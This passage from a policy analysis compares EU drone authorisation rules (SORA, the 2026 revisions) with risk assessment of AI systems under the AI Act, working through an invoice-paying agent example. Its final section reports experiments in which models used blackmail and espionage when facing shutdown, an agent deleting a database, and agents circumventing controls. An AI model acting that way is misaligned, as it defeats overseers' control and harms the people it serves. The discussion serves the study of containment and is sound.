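Most authorised operations are much simpler. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations* quotes EASA's estimate that about 70% take place in towns, within the pilot's sight and at SAIL I or II. Authorities therefore spend much of their time on flights at the bottom of the risk scale. EASA now thinks many of these flights belong in the open category, where they would need no authorisation.

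### Poor proxies and small operators

EASA's estimate supports the complaint that the rules use poor proxies for risk. The open category relies on simple limits, such as distance from people, to identify safe flights. If most flights that break these limits have a low SAIL, the limits exclude too many low-risk flights. But the evidence is incomplete, because EASA cites the "general belief", based on experience, that these flights are low-risk and gives no accident rates.

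Weight limits also influence what manufacturers build. Japan used to exempt drones under 200 grams from its main rules, so DJI, the largest drone maker, sold a 199-gram version of its Mavic Mini there. Elsewhere the model weighed 249 grams, just below the EU's 250-gram threshold. DroneXL reports that DJI saved the weight by fitting a smaller battery. A lighter drone hits people with less force, so designing for the threshold can make drones slightly safer, but a 50-gram difference hardly separates safe drones from dangerous ones.

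McLachlan and colleagues object that European and national rules treat model aeroplanes and multirotor drones alike. A model aeroplane needs a runway and must keep moving to stay in the air, while a multirotor can hover and take off from almost anywhere, so they might cause harm in different ways. But the EU rules partly allow for these differences by authorising model aircraft clubs separately.

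Small operators may also lack the expertise that SORA requires. Puliyski and Serbezov (2025), in *AI-Based Assistant for SORA*, call its demands a significant barrier for small operators and start-ups, and warn that mistakes can delay an application or cause it to fail. They did not survey operators, and they had an interest in showing that the process is difficult because they had built a chatbot to guide applicants through it. But their description fits the experience in Luxembourg, where even a university robotics group struggled.

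### Whether common rules opened a market

Common rules have made some things easier. An operator registers once, in its home country, and pilots' certificates are valid throughout the EU. A hobbyist or photographer flying in the open category no longer has to deal with the different national systems that existed before 2020.

It is harder to show that the rules created a market. Portuese (2024), in *Navigating the Skies of Regulation and Innovation*, argues that uniform rules give European companies clarity and encourage innovation, while American companies face more litigation and uncertainty. But the paper compares legal systems and does not measure how much the rules expanded the European market. The European Commission wrote in its 2022 drone strategy that the framework was "successfully contributing" to the sector's development, though it was judging its own policy. Its February 2026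 action plan on drone security cites a forecast that commercial drones will be worth about €14.5 billion by 2030, but a forecast cannot show what the rules have achieved.

The survey of authorisations suggests that the benefit has been uneven. Viable long-distance operations are concentrated in two countries, so common rules are probably not enough to open the market for these flights. Sparse population, public funding or a more experienced authority could each matter more than the text of the regulation, but the survey does not separate their effects.

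### The 2026 revisions

EASA's proposed changes (NPA 2026-103) would ease the rules for the specific category. Operators could fly more SAIL II operations under standard scenarios, submitting a declaration instead of waiting for an authorisation. Manufacturers would take over part of the safety assessment, and operators might not need a full SORA if the drone and its planned use had already passed an assessment against set standards. New scenarios would cover flights close to infrastructure and agricultural drones of up to 750 kg. Mobility Alliance's *EASA survey on simplification of 2019/947* describes the main aim as freeing authorities to work on more complex, medium-risk operations.

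A related proposal would let member states start U-space, the EU's system of digital traffic services for drones, with fewer than the four services now required. This would apply in quiet, low-altitude airspace away from towns, and EASA hopes it will make long-distance flights possible sooner.

The proposals would also make the open category stricter. The threshold for registration and basic training would fall from 250 to 100 grams, and drones above that weight would have to broadcast their identity. These changes follow a Commission plan to deal with hostile and careless drone flights, after sightings closed several European airports in late 2025. DroneXL objects that hostile operators will not register. That is a fair criticism of registration as a defence against sabotage, though it could still help police trace careless owners. *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), a French guide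 to the version published in September, complains that the changes will make already complex rules even denser.

The first changes to relieve operators could apply from mid-2028, but the whole revised system is unlikely to be working before 2031.

The British regulator has moved faster by revising its guidance instead of the law. According to sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026), the new text has applied since 1 October 2026 and gives applicants three ways to show compliance. For lower-risk requirements, they can submit a declaration. They can also agree with the regulator in advance on a method, such as a particular flight test, then collect the evidence and declare that they have done so. The most demanding option is to submit all the evidence for review.

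Agreeing on the method first would have helped the team in Luxembourg, which did not know what evidence would be enough. The guidance also replaces some judgement with numerical thresholds. Operators can generally assume that a drone hitting the ground with less than 175 joules of energy will not break through a standard building. Higher-energy impacts require an analysis of local building materials or, above 7,000 joules, crash tests and simulations.

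### The AI Act's own late standards

The AI Act has run into a similar problem. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems. CEN also writes the drone standards. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards or other support were available, with final dates in case of further delay. Lawmakers kept the final dates but dropped the link to standards. Under the adopted text, reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

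Late standards can also prevent manufacturers from assessing their own products. Some EU product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. If the product includes high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also follow standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and product law together. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting in general.

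Missing standards did less damage in the specific category than they may do under the AI Act. Aviation authorities could start authorising flights in 2020 because they could judge other kinds of evidence, even if they did so slowly and inconsistently. Most providers of high-risk AI systems will check their own compliance, so they depend more on standards to know what is sufficient.

The drone rules also restricted products that did not yet meet the new requirements. During the transition, an unlabelled drone of just under 2 kg had to stay 50 metres from people, while a labelled C2 drone could go as close as 30 metres, or 5 metres in low-speed mode. Unlabelled drones sold before 2024 can still fly in the open category, but those of 250 grams or more must stay far from people and built-up areas.

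The AI Act's postponement has no equivalent limits. The Act's bans still apply, as do other laws such as those on data protection. But a company can sell a recruitment system in mid-2027 without meeting the Act's requirements on risk management or human oversight. Those requirements will later apply to the system only if its design changes significantly after the December deadline or if it is meant for public authorities. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

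## Assessing an AI system by its operation

Several researchers have proposed judging an AI system by how and where people use it, much as SORA judges a flight. They based their methods on work about self-driving cars, climate change and AI governance, not on drone rules, of which writers on AI have so far made only limited use.

### Drone rules in earlier writing on AI

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) uses commercial drones to illustrate a system of licensed private regulators. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on the AI models in drones. These regulators would compete to sell oversight that achieves it, and drone companies would have to hire one of them. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

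A private regulator might, for example, test each model against a secret collection of adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input so that a model misreads it. Clark and Hadfield thought drones suited an experiment partly because few rules for them existed yet, although the EU had adopted its own the year before.

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reviewed EU drone law and other rules relevant to AI that acts through physical machines. They found that the drone law covers many aspects of aerial drones but mostly addresses drones that cannot truly navigate by themselves. They argue that robots entering homes and shops will need new procedures to certify that they operate safely.

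Neither Clark and Hadfield's example nor Perlo and colleagues' review of existing law presents the three drone categories or SORA as a model for AI in general, so the comparison has to combine separate proposals.

### Three proposals for scoring AI in use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes the proposal closest to the drone approach. It borrows from automated driving the concept of an "operational design domain", the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work safely. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, so each intended use needs its own assessment.

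Khlaaf's domain for AI has five parts: the application, the people involved, the points where harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these to find hazards. They grade each hazard on four levels of severity and five of frequency, add safeguards, and grade it again. In one sample entry, a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups gets the grade 2B, meaning the harm is critical and probable.

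The method includes no procedure for deciding whether a hazard is "probable". Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood out of scope because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The paper includes three sample hazards but no trial of the method.

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the AI Act's tiers but letting the same system fall into different tiers in different situations. It adapts a framework from climate research with four elements: the hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the safeguards already in place. These determine how severe and how likely the harm is, and a table converts severity and likelihood into a tier.

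The table is much coarser than SORA's scale. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, and a "serious" harm within that band counts as minimal risk. A one-in-ten chance of serious harm is therefore rated the same as a one-in-a-million chance. The table also does not specify whether the chance is per decision or per year.

Novelli and colleagues then check whether the tier is proportionate:

weight = (interference × value of the benefit) ÷ (importance of protection × value of the competing right)

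"Interference" is how far the tier's restrictions reduce the system's benefits. A result from 1 to 4 means the tier fits. For software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the calculation is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, the upper limit of that range. If an assessor scored the competing right at 2 instead of 4, the result would be 8 and the tier would have to change. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assign binding values to fundamental rights in advance. This calculation is their only worked example, and they did not test the method on a real system.

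*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) assesses individual actions by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A language model identifies the circumstances of an action and scores it on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. AURA combines the scores into a weighted average from 0 to 100. Under its sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead, one between 30 and 60 needs safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person.

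In the paper's sample case, an agent is about to submit personal data to an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address and verify the user. Satta Chiris and Mishra do not test whether such scores predict harm.

Averaging can also hide a severe danger. If an action gets the worst possible score on one of five equally weighted dimensions and zero on the rest, its total is 20 and the action goes ahead. AURA can flag uneven scores and let fixed rules override the average. SORA avoids the problem because the more serious of the two dangers it assesses effectively sets the grade.

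### Illustration: an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its accounts inbox, its purchasing records and a bank account holding €2 million. The agent pays about 40 invoices each working day, or 10,000 a year, averaging €400 each.

The AI Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so the agent would probably be minimal-risk however much money it controlled. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says more generally that AI agents do not necessarily count as high-risk under the Act.

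The company first describes the operation: what the agent does, which systems it can reach, who can send it invoices and who could lose money. This step works well. Khlaaf's categories prompt the company to include suppliers, who suffer if the agent pays late, and invoices, which a fraudster could write to mislead the agent. The company also has to name the model version in the description, since an update may change how the agent behaves.

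The company should next estimate the risk without safeguards. A plan to fly slowly does not lower SORA's initial ground score, and the company should likewise base its estimate on what a malfunctioning agent could do, not on the usual €400 payment. The agent could empty the account, so the worst direct loss is €2 million.

The likelihood is much harder to estimate. The company may know how often its clerks pay the wrong amount, but an agent may make different mistakes. Results from another workplace may not help either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version with better oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. This supports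 assessing each operation separately, but it also means that a company cannot assume its failure rate will match another's.

The company then has its bank block any payment that is above €2,000, would take the day's total above €20,000, or goes to anyone outside a list of approved suppliers. The agent cannot edit that list. Staff check each day's payments before they allow the next day's, and pay larger invoices themselves.

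| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | €2 million | €2,000 |
| Possible payees | Anyone | Approved suppliers |
| Largest direct loss before staff check | €2 million | €20,000 |
| Chance that a payment is wrong | Unknown | Unknown |

These limits work because the bank enforces them. An instruction in the agent's prompt would be weaker, because a malfunction that causes a wrong payment could also make the agent ignore the instruction. SORA applies a similar rule to a drone's parachute, which has to work even when the drone malfunctions. The daily limit matters as well as the limit on each payment, because an agent could split a €10,000 invoice into five payments that are each within the per-payment limit.

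The remaining risk is only partly measurable. The largest direct loss has fallen a hundredfold, which would count for two points on a scale like SORA's. But the yearly loss depends on the error rate. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the company makes about one wrong payment a year and loses at most €2,000. If one in 100 is wrong, it makes about 100 and could lose up to €200,000, though known suppliers would probably return some of it. The limits also don't cap the harm from late payments or leaked bank details, and there is no agreed way to add these to the financial loss. Khlaaf's scale distinguishes "moderate" from "negligible" loss of assets but gives no amounts for either.

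Finally, the company has to prove that the limits work and that the error rate is low enough. It can easily test the limits by attempting a payment of €2,001 and checking that the bank refuses it. The error rate is far harder to prove. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the company would need the system to process about 30,000 representative test invoices without an error. That is three years of its own invoices, and a new version of the model could require another test.

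A drone operator can look up in a table how much proof its Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) requires. The company has no such table, so it cannot tell whether a possible loss of €20,000 a day requires a declaration, test records or an outside review.

### Agents with no fixed task

The invoice agent is unusually easy to describe. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that risk assessment needs a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity assessors can estimate. A general agent meets none of these conditions. "Helping users" is too broad a purpose for assessors to identify specific risks, and a narrower one would misdescribe the product. The agent can combine actions in ways its developer never foresaw. It can also change its surroundings, for example by sending an email or starting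 a transaction, which changes how likely various harms are.

The best reply also comes from Faroldi, who argues that if an agent works in a closed setting, assessors can estimate how likely it is to break defined constraints. The invoice agent's constraints might be never to pay the same invoice twice and never to pay more than the invoice states. A drone, too, can fly to many places its operator never planned to visit, and the authorisation limits where it may go.

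This reply works only if the company actually restricts the agent. Much of a personal assistant's appeal is that it can write emails, browse the web and spend money as needed, and tight limits would remove that. For such agents, Faroldi proposes designs in which the agent treats legal rules as reasons for action, but concedes that this is technically demanding. Operation-based assessment therefore suits agents with narrow access but offers no workable method for the most general ones.

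### Harm to rights

With SORA, assessors can estimate deaths on the ground because they know roughly how large an area a crash affects and how many people are in it. Unfair rejection by a recruitment system has no equivalent of crash energy or population density. Assessors could count the applicants and compare error rates between groups, but they could not determine from those figures how much discrimination is acceptable.

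One reply is that drone safety rules do not score harms to rights either. In *The Governance of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, Pagallo and Bassi (2020) describe how the EU regulates drone safety through centralised aviation law and personal data through the General Data Protection Regulation, which makes organisations accountable for how they comply. An AI regime could likewise score physical and financial harm by operation and leave rights to other laws.

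That division would work for the invoice agent, whose main danger is financial, but badly for recruitment or predicting reoffending, where harm to rights is the main reason to regulate. Novelli and colleagues try to include rights in the score, but their result depends on weights that reasonable assessors could set differently. For these uses, fixed duties such as human oversight and bias checks are easier to defend than a numerical score, even if they fit some cases poorly.

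### No agreed failure rate

JARUS could take its safety target from crewed aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that no major framework for AI regulation specifies an acceptable level of risk in numbers. In aviation, by contrast, safety-critical functions such as flight control may fail no more than once per billion hours.

Levy and Perl propose that an authority set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then estimate whether the system stays below the maximum. The test makes many small random changes to an input and measures how close the model comes to a wrong answer, without access to the model's internal workings. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%.

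This answers part of the objection because it separates the political choice of a limit from the technical work of checking it. But the test assumes that the model's scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl concede that this does not always hold, and give the example of language models processing text with typing errors. The test also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, so it would miss a fraudster who designs an invoice to deceive the agent.

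Regulators could start with human performance as a simpler benchmark. Just as JARUS compared drones with crewed aviation, an authority could require an invoice agent to lose no more per million euros paid than human clerks do. The practical difficulty is that companies would first have to collect reliable data on their clerks' mistakes. Finding a benchmark is much harder for tasks that no person has done at the same speed or scale.

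### Identical copies that fail together

Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, whereas hardware parts often fail at random. A design fault produces the same error wherever the same conditions occur. If 1,000 companies used the invoice agent under the same limits, a faulty update could cost them €20 million together in a day, even though each company's assessment would show a maximum loss of €20,000.

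SORA is of little help here because its scores do not change with the number of flights. But drones of the same model can also share a design fault, which is one reason for EASA to check designs while national authorities check operators. AI regulation could divide responsibility in a similar way. Providers would test the shared model and release updates to a few customers first, and each company would remain responsible for its own limits.

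These measures would reduce but not remove the danger of simultaneous failure. Someone would also have to add up the exposure across all users, which no single company using the system can do. An authority or the provider could keep that total and require stronger proof as it grows.

### Agents that work around their limits

Assessing an agent's assigned task is of little use if the agent does something else. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite Anthropic experiments, designed to provoke misbehaviour, in which leading models used blackmail and espionage when they faced shutdown or replacement. They also cite a case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database.

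A drone that flies away poses a similar problem, which is why SORA requires containment. Perlo and colleagues quote a related requirement in EU machinery law that certain machines must not perform actions beyond their "defined task and movement space".

For the invoice agent, containment means that the bank enforces the payment limits and the agent has no general internet access and only the passwords it needs. Filters that inspect one output at a time are not enough because, as Faroldi argues, the harm may come from a sequence of actions that each look harmless.

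Containment is harder for an agent than for a drone in two respects. Assessors using SORA can set a distance within which a drone might come down, but there is no comparable radius for an agent with internet access. Faroldi also warns that an agent may circumvent the controls on it, which a runaway drone does not try to do. Testers therefore have to give the agent a reason to get past its limits and see whether it can, since a test in which it only does its job would not show whether the containment holds.
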